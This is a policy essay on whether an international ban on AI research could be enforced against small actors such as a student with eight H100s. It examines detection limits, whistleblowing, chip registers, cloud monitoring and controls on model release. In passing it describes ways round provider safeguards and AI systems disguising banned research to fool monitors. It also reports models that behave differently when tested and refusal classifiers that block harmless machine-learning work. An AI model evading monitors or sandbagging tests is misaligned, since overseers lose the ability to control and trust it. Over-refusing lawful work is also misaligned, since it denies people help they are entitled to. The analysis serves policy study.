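Estimates of g can differ enormously depending on which models one compares. In Epoch AI's data on training and scores, DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 about 21 months later with less than a sixth of the computing, which gives a g of 2.8 a year. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after only three months with an eighth of the computing, which gives a g of about 4,000. No training method improves that fast. DeepSeek was probably already using its computing more efficiently than Anthropic, so most of the difference came from the companies themselves rather than from three months of progress. The figures for closed models are also outsiders' estimates.

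The estimate also depends on which measure of performance is held constant. Gundlach and colleagues used prediction error. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be higher because they also include gains from better data, post-training, and tuning models for the benchmarks. They may describe fairly well how fast imitators catch up, but still be a poor guide to how fast anyone discovers better methods.

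The formula also assumes that g is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict this, so part of the gain would disappear as the run shrank toward 10^22 FLOP. There may also be a floor on the compute needed, since a small model can store only so much knowledge. If g stayed at 3 for ten years, the student's server would need only an hour and a half to train a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today, which is hard to believe.

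If chips also became cheaper, so that the same money bought 40% more computing each year, the student's budget would cover the whole gap in 3.2 years at g = 3, compared with 4.2 years from better methods alone. But cheaper chips do not reduce a run's FLOP, so they would not bring it under a legal threshold.

Governments could keep lowering the thresholds in response. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that as a violation takes less computing, more actors can commit one and enforcement costs more. If both thresholds were cut a hundredfold, the MIRI agreement would require approval for any run above 10^20 FLOP, which would include training a billion-parameter model that the student can train overnight.

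### If the leaders stopped

All of these rates come from a period when the leading companies were advancing quickly and others could learn from them. One way to learn is distillation, in which a developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can save a lot of computing, because the developer doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese companies are widely believed to have made much of their progress this way, though several deny it.

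The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on hacking despite its strong general results. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, closed models that refused to help with AI research would also make that skill harder to copy.

Copying became harder in late 2026. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and closed models now reveal less of their reasoning. The United States also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. Raschka's December figure of 93 days does not support this forecast, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, probably too soon to show the full effect of these changes.

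If the leading companies stopped training new models but kept selling access to their existing ones, open-weight developers could go on copying until they had nearly caught up. The lag in months could keep growing even as the difference in capability shrank, so it would be a misleading measure. To go further, open-weight developers would have to find new methods themselves and pay for the experiments that fail. Progress would probably slow, since much of the earlier research came from the companies that had stopped. A four-month lag while the companies are competing therefore doesn't imply that open-weight developers would pass them four months after they stopped.

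Open models might not catch up if the ban also applied to their developers. The companies behind the best open-weight models have large clusters too, and DeepSeek could not lawfully train another V4-Pro under the MIRI agreement. Small actors could keep and fine-tune the models they had already downloaded, but any new models they trained would start far behind. Training Covenant-72B used less than half of the 10^24 FLOP that the agreement allows, and its developers would have needed approval even for that.

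## Whether a small project can be detected

No published method would let inspectors find a student's eight chips from outside a building. The student herself is much easier to find, because she wants to publish her results and others in her department know roughly what she does. Someone who works alone on hardware at home and tells no one would probably go undetected.

### Three tasks for inspectors

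Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a cluster of AI chips can get before enforcement stops working. They assume an agreement that requires governments to monitor any cluster large enough to be used to break the rules. Inspectors then have to prevent prohibited uses of monitored chips, make sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find undeclared chips.

Policing monitored chips becomes more expensive as the legal limit falls, but it remains possible. Inspectors can install cameras, measure the chips' power use and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power. Governments could also still track each new chip from the factory, because only a handful of factories can make them. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

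Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. With a lower limit, inspectors have to find smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings and are hidden among many more of them. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began. But the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus on controlling chips that inspectors already know about.

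### How large a site has to be

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and in a satellite image it differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, plus a row for the student's server, calculated at the same power per chip. The last column, from a 2023 estimate, counts data centres of every kind, most of which do not run AI.

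| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 8 (the student's server) | 8 kW | The room's own air conditioning | No estimate |

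A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs as much cooling as a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need towers, only the kind of chiller that cools a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

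In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to pick out data centres in satellite images, and his test of it fits this pattern. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster. Four sites are a very small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so even a 1% error rate would give inspectors tens of thousands of wrong addresses.

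Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has counted 137 of the mines. A 100 kW site is even harder to pick out, because millions of mid-sized businesses have refrigerators or other equipment that never switches off. The student's server draws about as much power as an electric car on a home charger. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much, because a training run's heavy traffic stays between the chips. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a city.

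Satellite images mostly reveal sites 1,250 times the size of the student's server. The proposed legal limits are also far below the size of those sites. The MIRI agreement would require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would require licences. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the threshold at 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s. To enforce any of these limits, governments would have to rely on sales records or on owners declaring their chips.

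A search for heat or power also gets harder each year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt every year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW in five years. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings, partly because, when they wrote, more than 80% of the power in data centres went to work other than AI. All the size limits above assume that nobody is hiding the site. Scher and Thiergart think a government that tried could probably conceal 5,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites up to twenty times larger.

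None of this covers gaming cards, because Koopmanschap and Barten's study excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to pool many home computers, but that doesn't apply to a hobbyist with two cards.

### Tracing chips through their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only what is technically possible. They set aside legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which might stop enforcement before technical limits do, and they did not test whether anyone could find a cluster in practice. The closest thing to such a test is Epoch AI's search for the world's large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers start with news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work, then check permits and company documents.

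The sites Epoch AI has found hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. Epoch AI adds that sites below 100 MW, which are less likely to attract attention, could together hold a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site mostly visible at just 10 MW. Epoch AI was looking for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. But knowing which pictures to check is probably harder than recognising a data centre in one.

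Investigators can learn more from sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million untraced chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would also be enough for 125,000 servers like the student's.

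The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* describes the group's hypothetical deal between the United States and China, under which it estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, partly through customer records. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips, or 38,000 servers. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group calls its work on covert projects a best guess and says that its members had different intuitions. Experience with American export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

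The student's university, however, bought the server openly, so a register of chip sales could lead inspectors to it. They would then know that the department owned eight H100s, but not whether anyone was using them for AI research.

### Looking for people instead

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They argue that checking anything smaller could mean intruding on modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and that inspectors who rely on random samples might be unable to tell a small violation from ordinary error. They think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could expose a large violation, but they doubt that these methods would be reliable for small deployments, because so few people need to be involved.

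Scher has three kinds of violator in mind: secret government programmes, known AI companies, and small actors, meaning "rogue academics" and other researchers who have few resources and may act out of ideology. If the academics make any progress, he expects it to come slowly, through many people's contributions, or from a wholly new approach. He also considers a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and Barnett found that a cluster of that size was enough for half of past innovations.

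Scher's catalogue contains 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with a research ban. Seventeen apply to organisations or chips that inspectors already know about, eight are for finding or preventing covert projects, and three would limit the spread of models and methods. He ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Many have precedents in other fields, such as arms control, but he reports no trial of any of them against a banned AI project.

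Inspectors would know about some university groups, because Scher would treat researchers as high-risk if their lawful work resembled the banned kind. These researchers might have to register their plans before starting, get papers approved before publication, and let an AI system review their code. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and leave deliberate offenders with less of an excuse. But registration would not fit automated research very well, because the student could register the page of instructions she writes each evening but not the six hundred experiments her agent will choose overnight.

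### Papers and public code

People who break the ban openly are the easiest to catch. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects and analyses scientific papers as part of its checks on nuclear programmes, and Scher thinks inspectors could easily do the same for AI. An academic's paper gives her name, university and method, often with a link to the code. An open-source project reveals even more, because a public repository records each change and its date. Inspectors could not use this method to find an individual who publishes nothing, and they would still have to identify contributors who use pseudonyms, some of whom may live in countries outside the agreement.

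A paper may not show how automated the research was. That wouldn't matter under either version of MIRI's Article VIII, which restricts research by subject. But under a rule like the precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill, inspectors would have to find out what the researcher's system could do. They couldn't tell that from a finished training method, which looks the same whether an agent or a person found it.

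Once researchers know that inspectors read their papers, some will stop the research and others will continue it without writing about it. Those academics will be as hard to find as hobbyists, unless a colleague discloses the work.

### Colleagues and interviews

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He points to a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme as a model. It pays informants 10–30% of the money collected from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A share of a student's fine would be too small to attract many informants, so a government that wanted reports on small actors would probably have to offer fixed rewards.

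Several people could blow the whistle on the student's project: her adviser, who discusses it with her, the people in her office, who hear about it, and the server's administrator, who can see which programs are running. Anyone who reads an open-source project's code can report it, even without inside knowledge. A flatmate might report the individual working at home.

Automation makes whistleblowing less useful because it removes the witnesses. Running six hundred experiments a night once took a team of engineers, any of whom might have gone to the authorities. With an agent, one person can do it alone. Scher similarly argues that covert projects in general need both experts and chips while AI is bad at research, but only chips once it is good enough. Open-ended research may still need human judgement, but one person can supply it.

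Inspectors could also question researchers directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher would have inspectors ask high-risk researchers whether they had done any banned research since the ban began. Questioning thousands or tens of thousands of people would be a big job but a manageable one. The list would include academics in the field and the better-known contributors to open-source projects, but not a hobbyist whose AI agent supplied most of the skill.

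People can lie in interviews. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors test 20,000 researchers, 200 of whom have broken the ban, and the test catches 80% of the violators but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 160 violators and 1,980 innocent people. Scher would use results like these only as a reason to investigate further.

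### Warrants and undercover work

A search of the student's server would quickly show what she had done. Researchers need to keep records, and she has a log of every experiment and the instructions she wrote for the agent. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches to prevent governments from protecting their own researchers or harassing foreign ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no country has ever requested one.

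Inspectors need a reason to ask for a warrant, so they can use warrants to confirm a suspicion but rarely to find a violator they know nothing about. For an academic or open-source project, the published work would be reason enough. For a hobbyist, inspectors would need other evidence, perhaps payment records for rented chips. Undercover officers could also pose as organisers of a secret project and see who volunteered. Neither method would catch someone who owned the hardware and didn't want to join a project.

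### Watching what known chips do

A hobbyist who rents chips is more exposed than one who owns a gaming card. Scher suggests that software could scan all prompts and answers on monitored chips for signs of banned research. Many AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses. He thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the scanning covered everything would be hard. Scanning by companies that host large open-weight models could reach many small actors, though not the student, who runs a smaller model on two chips of her own.

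Inspectors could also classify work by chip behaviour, such as power and memory bandwidth use. Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way. If the law banned all new training, inspectors would only have to distinguish training from use of a finished model. Most research bans would be harder to enforce this way, because a permitted experiment and a forbidden one can put the same load on a chip. A medical researcher who trains a small model for diagnosis, which Article VIII explicitly allows, might produce much the same readings as the student.

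### A check before large training runs

A secret discovery is most useful for training a large model, which requires a large cluster that inspectors can find. Scher therefore proposes that anyone who trains a model on a monitored cluster submit all the code for review. To protect trade secrets, he suggests an automated reviewer, which would check that every method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. If it flagged an unfamiliar rule for adjusting the model's parameters, inspectors could ask where the rule came from.

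This would work best against discoveries like the Transformer, whose value grows with scale. If the student invented something comparable, she would need someone else's cluster to use it in a frontier-sized run, and she would have to get it past the reviewer there.

Small improvements would be harder to catch. The *AutoScientists* agents' most valuable change was halving the batch size, which a reviewer would hardly call a new method and a company could have found through ordinary tuning. A program with dozens of such changes might train noticeably faster and still pass review. The reviewer would also need a list of methods with dates. Otherwise, once the student had published her method, a company could claim it was already known.

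The check would apply only to monitored chips, as Scher acknowledges, so a government with a secret data centre could read the student's paper and use her method there. It would miss improvements to agent software, since these need no training run. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that the code they reviewed was the code that ran, which Scher says will take significant research and development.

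Scher also suggests testing finished models. If governments restrict both computing and research, a sudden jump in capability over earlier models would be a sign that someone used a forbidden method. However, researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into its training, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A surprising score could therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

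### The cost of looking everywhere

A government would have to monitor a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong to find a hobbyist who runs an agent on two gaming cards and tells no one. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse his methods for political repression, excessive surveillance, suppressing legitimate research or obtaining secrets. Well-meaning governments could also do harm by designing the restrictions badly. He considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive but thinks some of his other methods would need extremely careful safeguards. For example, an agency that approves AI papers before publication could delay one that embarrassed the government, and software that scans everything people ask a chatbot would also scan their medical questions.

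Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of people. For a small actor, the two kinds of monitoring are hard to separate. A record of what the student's agent did overnight would contain her instructions and most of her unpublished ideas.

How much of this monitoring to accept depends partly on how dangerous one thinks a small project could be. Scher and Thiergart argue that the risks from dangerous AI activities will usually outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring, and they call tracking relevant personnel potentially promising, despite their concerns about privacy and national sovereignty. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing, partly to prevent government overreach, so nobody would inspect the student's server. They concede, though, that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use.

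## Stopping the inputs before they reach small actors

Searching for small projects is expensive and intrusive, so governments might prefer to control the few suppliers those projects depend on. A handful of companies publish the best open-weight models or sell access to the best closed ones, and most people download models and code from two websites, Hugging Face and GitHub. An order to one supplier can affect thousands of users whom inspectors would never find. But it can't stop someone who no longer needs anything from that supplier, such as a student who has already downloaded the model and code for her project.

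### Limits on models and their release

Scher suggests that an international agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors would sort the training data into code and everything else, then test the model, probably fine-tuning it first to bring out skills that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

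The 5% cap on code would force developers to reduce the share of code in their training data, since Meta reported that code made up about 17% of the training data for Llama 3. But Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so the cap would still have allowed it 750 billion tokens of code. In 2021 OpenAI needed only 100 billion to turn a language model into Codex, its first coding model.

People who download a model can also train it further on code. The student's whole server could train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.7 billion tokens of code a day, and in two months that would add up to as many tokens as OpenAI used to train Codex.

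The limit on test scores would prevent this only if testers could predict what users would do to the model later. Scher concedes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. GLM-4.7, for example, scored far higher on two *PostTrainBench* tasks in a specialised agent framework than it had averaged in a general one. A tester using only the general framework might have judged it harmless.

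Both caps would be expensive, because writing software is one of the main things people pay AI companies for. A government could instead let companies train capable models but forbid them to publish the weights. This would mainly hurt publishers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon, and people who can't use a closed model, perhaps because their data is confidential.

A ban on publication would affect every kind of small actor, including the hobbyist with two gaming cards. It would fail if a company in a country outside the agreement published a comparable model, or if someone stole the weights and put them online. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced government. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next flagship model from November 2026 to January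 2027, partly to protect the model's weights better against theft.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act bans publishing a model on the grounds that it can do AI research. The closest precedent Scher offers is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, put software for breaking into computers on its control list. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights, and the next administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

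### The case for open release

Researchers can do things with an open-weight model that they can't do with a closed one, such as inspect the calculations inside it, retrain it to see which behaviours survive, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Much AI safety research depends on this. Open models also give customers an alternative if a closed provider raises its prices or refuses to serve them. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet.

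Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argues that wide access could even slow the leading companies down. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he proposes that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stand still while others caught up. (Howard himself does not want to slow self-improvement. He was telling companies that do want to how they should go about it.)

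The plan would still let two companies push the frontier forward by taking turns. Once a rival used the best model to build a better one, the first company would no longer be in the lead and could resume its own research. Anthropic's 14-day pledge is a very small version of Howard's idea, and The Geek reports that the pledge exempts safety research.

Supporters of limits can reply that most of the benefits of openness don't require the strongest models to be open. Academics could study weaker models, and companies could let vetted outsiders examine the strongest ones, whereas nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. This reply is only partly convincing, because some safety problems may appear only in the strongest models, and the companies would choose who could examine them. As long as open models are useful mainly for tuning small training programs, the case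 for releasing them seems stronger than the case for a ban. The case for release would weaken if open models became good at the open-ended research that the agents failed at in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

### Anthropic's limits on Fable 5

Companies that sell closed models can refuse to help with AI research, and Anthropic already does. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several classifiers, programs that scan requests for restricted subjects. One looks for work that would speed up frontier AI development. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives three examples: building pre-training software, linking many machines to train a model, and designing AI chips. Anthropic says it worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards, though it is unsure how serious the danger is.

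At first, Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened. In a narrow set of cases, it would alter their requests or steer the model's answers, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile", as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports.

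Anthropic apologised within two days and made the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. With a hidden safeguard, the company could target requests more narrowly, with very few false alarms, and release the model sooner. By that reasoning, the visible version probably blocks more innocent work than the hidden one would have. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

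How a flagged request is handled now depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers the request, and the user sees a notice. A program that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason, and its developer can set it to send the request to another model automatically. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, still lists this category of refusal and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The company charges for these refusals to discourage people from probing its safeguards on a large scale.

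The restriction would barely slow the student down. Even if the classifier caught every request she made, she could still use Opus 4.8, which did all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment and is only slightly less capable than the model she would lose. The classifier might also miss her requests entirely, because an instruction to halve the batch size in a training file looks like ordinary programming. A start-up that asked for help training a model across a thousand chips would be much easier to spot.

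The limits have hindered outside evaluators more. They kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Fable 5 as a researcher. Buntz (2026) calls this "a safety decision with a real cost to public measurement" in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Lawmakers who want to ban models that can automate AI research need these measurements to know which models qualify.

Evaluators who work with Anthropic have better access to its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that METR's test results were consistent with the company's own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. It also says that Anthropic sometimes gives outside testers versions of its models without the usual training against harmful requests. Academics who want to check the company's claims independently cannot count on the same access.

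Refusals can also make test scores misleading. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On the text questions it answered, it was at least as accurate as every other model compared. AI research has a separate classifier, which may be more precise, but a low score on a research benchmark could also reflect refusals more than lack of skill. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month before the release, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

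Anthropic's motives are also disputed. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and its documentation now gives those terms as the reason for the refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* considers the restriction legitimate even if the motive is partly commercial. Will Brown, research lead at Prime Intellect, told reporters that Anthropic seemed to be saying "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to Futurism. Anthropic can still use its models for its own research, and it offers selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model without these classifiers. It can also change the policy at any time, so a government that wants a ban has good reason not to leave enforcement to providers.

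Some users get around a provider's rules. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes a large covert campaign to copy the abilities of one of Anthropic's Fable- or Mythos-class models into another model. A small actor is unlikely to run such a campaign but could use the resulting model if somebody published it.

### Websites that host models and code

Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model or program under their own rules or because a court orders it. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on offensive posts from the message board 4chan. People had already copied it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody put them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down the copies, but the weights kept circulating.

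Large models are only slightly harder to share. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so the student could download it in 18 minutes over a 100-megabit connection. Kimi K3, compressed the same way, would take 31 hours. A website that searched for exact copies of a banned file would also miss even slightly fine-tuned versions.

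Agent software is even smaller. Autoresearch consists of three files, and a competent programmer could write something similar from a description, probably with help from an AI assistant. Banning such software would also be awkward for the platforms, because people use much of the same code to automate ordinary programming.

Removal would hurt an open-source project more than the student. Its contributors need a shared place to store code, report bugs and find new members, and some would leave if it moved to an obscure site. Removal would also keep out casual newcomers who try whatever is popular. The platforms would have to pay for the reviews and handle complaints from people whose lawful work they had deleted by mistake. They already remove malware and illegal material, but there is no well-known case of a platform removing a model because it could do AI research.

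### Cloud companies

A cloud company could ask for proof of identity before renting out AI chips, much as a bank does before opening an account. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later the rule was still a proposal, and it would not have covered an American student.

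Identity checks would mainly deter people who want to stay anonymous. The student could show her university card, say truthfully that she studied machine learning, and rent eight H100s for the night. At $3 an hour per chip, eight hours would cost $192, which would not stand out among other customers' bills. The provider would have a record of her name, though, which would help an investigator who already suspected her.

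To learn what she was doing, the company would have to monitor the work itself. Scher warns that users or their AI systems could disguise forbidden research to fool the software that scans prompts and answers. Because running a finished model takes few chips, he thinks governments could be confident in this kind of monitoring only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. A few small providers that ignored the rules could serve many small actors.

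Monitoring would also affect customers who do no AI research. A hospital that rents chips to analyse patient records would have to let its provider inspect that work, or trust that the monitoring software looked only for training experiments. Large cloud companies could spread the cost of monitoring over many customers, but an individual who rents out a few spare gaming cards might decide the business was no longer worth running.

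### Chips that accept only approved models

Chips are the input with the fewest suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a register of where AI chips are. An agency would record each new chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to the building where it is installed.

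Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work no matter how low the legal limit was, although someone who needed only eight chips could steal them in transit more easily than someone who needed thousands. The register would miss older chips that nobody had declared or traced, and it would not show what any chip was being used for.

Scher also considers blocking chips from running models that could do restricted research. Governments could publish a list of permitted models, a list of forbidden ones, or a maximum model size. He thinks a list of permitted models makes the most sense, because it is hard to show that an unfamiliar model couldn't do the research. Each chip would need a trustworthy way to report which model it was running, which is difficult when chipmakers and AI companies keep their designs secret.

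A list of permitted models would interfere with any kind of training, because newly trained models wouldn't be on it. The student's experiments produce nearly six hundred new models a night. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop a medical researcher from training a small diagnostic model on the same kind of chip, even though the MIRI agreement would permit that work. If governments exempted small models, the student's experiments would be legal again, and the list would only limit which model her agent could use. A list of forbidden models would be less disruptive, but she could evade it by fine-tuning a banned model until the chip no longer recognised it.

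The closest precedent is digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that companies put on films, music and software. Scher acknowledges that DRM has a poor track record. Hobbyists broke the lock on DVDs in 1999 and published a program that let anyone copy the discs. One skilled person can defeat such a lock for everybody, because others only need to download the result.

Nvidia tried something closer to an approved-use rule in 2021. To leave more cards for gamers, it limited how fast some new gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and in 2022 a cryptocurrency-mining company published a way to remove it on others.

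Data-centre chips could be harder to unlock than gaming cards, since inspectors could check them on site. Three of the eight proposals call for chips that need a licence to keep working, so an agency could disable a chip by declining to renew its licence. Every chip owner would then depend on that agency, including those who had never trained a model. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips to China, but those rules control who gets a chip rather than which models it runs. Chips that run only approved models are still just a proposal. The student's H100s were not built for such a scheme, and she could keep them offline so that nobody could update them remotely.

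### Grants, universities and conferences

Academics depend on institutions that already impose many conditions on their research. At American universities, for example, ethics boards must approve federally funded research on human subjects. Scher treats these boards as a precedent for registering AI research plans, though he notes that they are slow and that software could review plans much faster. A funder could refuse to pay for automated AI research, and a university could forbid it on its own machines.

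Conferences could reject papers based on experiments that AI agents ran. In 2023 ICML, one of the largest AI conferences, banned papers containing text written by a language model, unless the text was part of an experiment. That rule covered only the writing, and a reviewer can't tell whether an agent or a person ran the experiments. Conferences would have to rely on authors to tell the truth. Many would, because a false declaration could end a career, but others would post their results online instead of submitting them.

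The US government can also stop the publication of patent applications that threaten national security, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher cites. The law would seldom affect AI academics, who usually publish their methods without applying for a patent.

A funder could easily add these conditions to its next round of grants. They would mostly affect researchers who publish their work and are easiest to find. A hobbyist would lose nothing, and a small company with private investors could carry on as before unless the research also became illegal. In that case, Scher expects investors to pull back too. He informally guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative, and it is mostly about large developers. No major funder or conference has announced a general ban on automated AI research.

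### Before and after a release

Suppose a closed model that appears in January can do research no open-weight model can, and an open-weight model matches it in May, after a typical lag of four months. If a ban on publishing such weights takes effect in March, neither the student nor the hobbyist ever gets the model. If it takes effect in June, both may already have copies, and the ban can stop only later, better models.

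Few legislatures could pass a law in four months. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee two months after its introduction. To act in time, a government would need a law already in force, with a test that triggered the ban as soon as any model, open or closed, passed a certain score. The test would have to be accurate, because it could block a useful model by mistake, and failing to catch a dangerous one would be permanent.

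Governments have more time to act on closed models because they can restrict them after release. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic suspended access following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it was working to restore access, and its documentation again explains how to use the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the directive would have come too late to stop anyone who had already downloaded them from using the model.

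Restricting closed models first could also push researchers toward open ones. A student who keeps getting refusals from Claude has a good reason to download GLM or Qwen, and once she does, later rules for closed providers will not affect her. Limits on releasing open models make the other controls more effective by removing this alternative.

The table compares a student who owns her server and has already downloaded a model with one who rents chips and uses a closed model.

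| Control | Owns the server and has the model | Rents chips and uses a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on releasing weights | Stop her getting better models later | Leave her fewer alternatives to the closed model |
| Refusals by closed providers | No effect | Some requests go to a weaker model or get no answer |
| Removal from hosting websites | Little effect, apart from missed updates | Harder to get agent software she has not yet copied |
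| Cloud identity checks and monitoring | No effect | A record of her name, and possibly a warning about her experiments |
| Chip register | May show that she owns eight H100s | Shows only where the cloud company's chips are |
| Approved-model chips | No effect on the chips she has | Could stop her experiments, if the cloud company installs such chips |
| Conditions from funders, universities and conferences | Strong effect while she wants a degree or a grant | The same |

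For the student who owns everything she needs, the strongest control is her university, and it would no longer apply once she graduated. Her downloaded model would slowly fall behind newer ones, though better agent software would partly make up for this.

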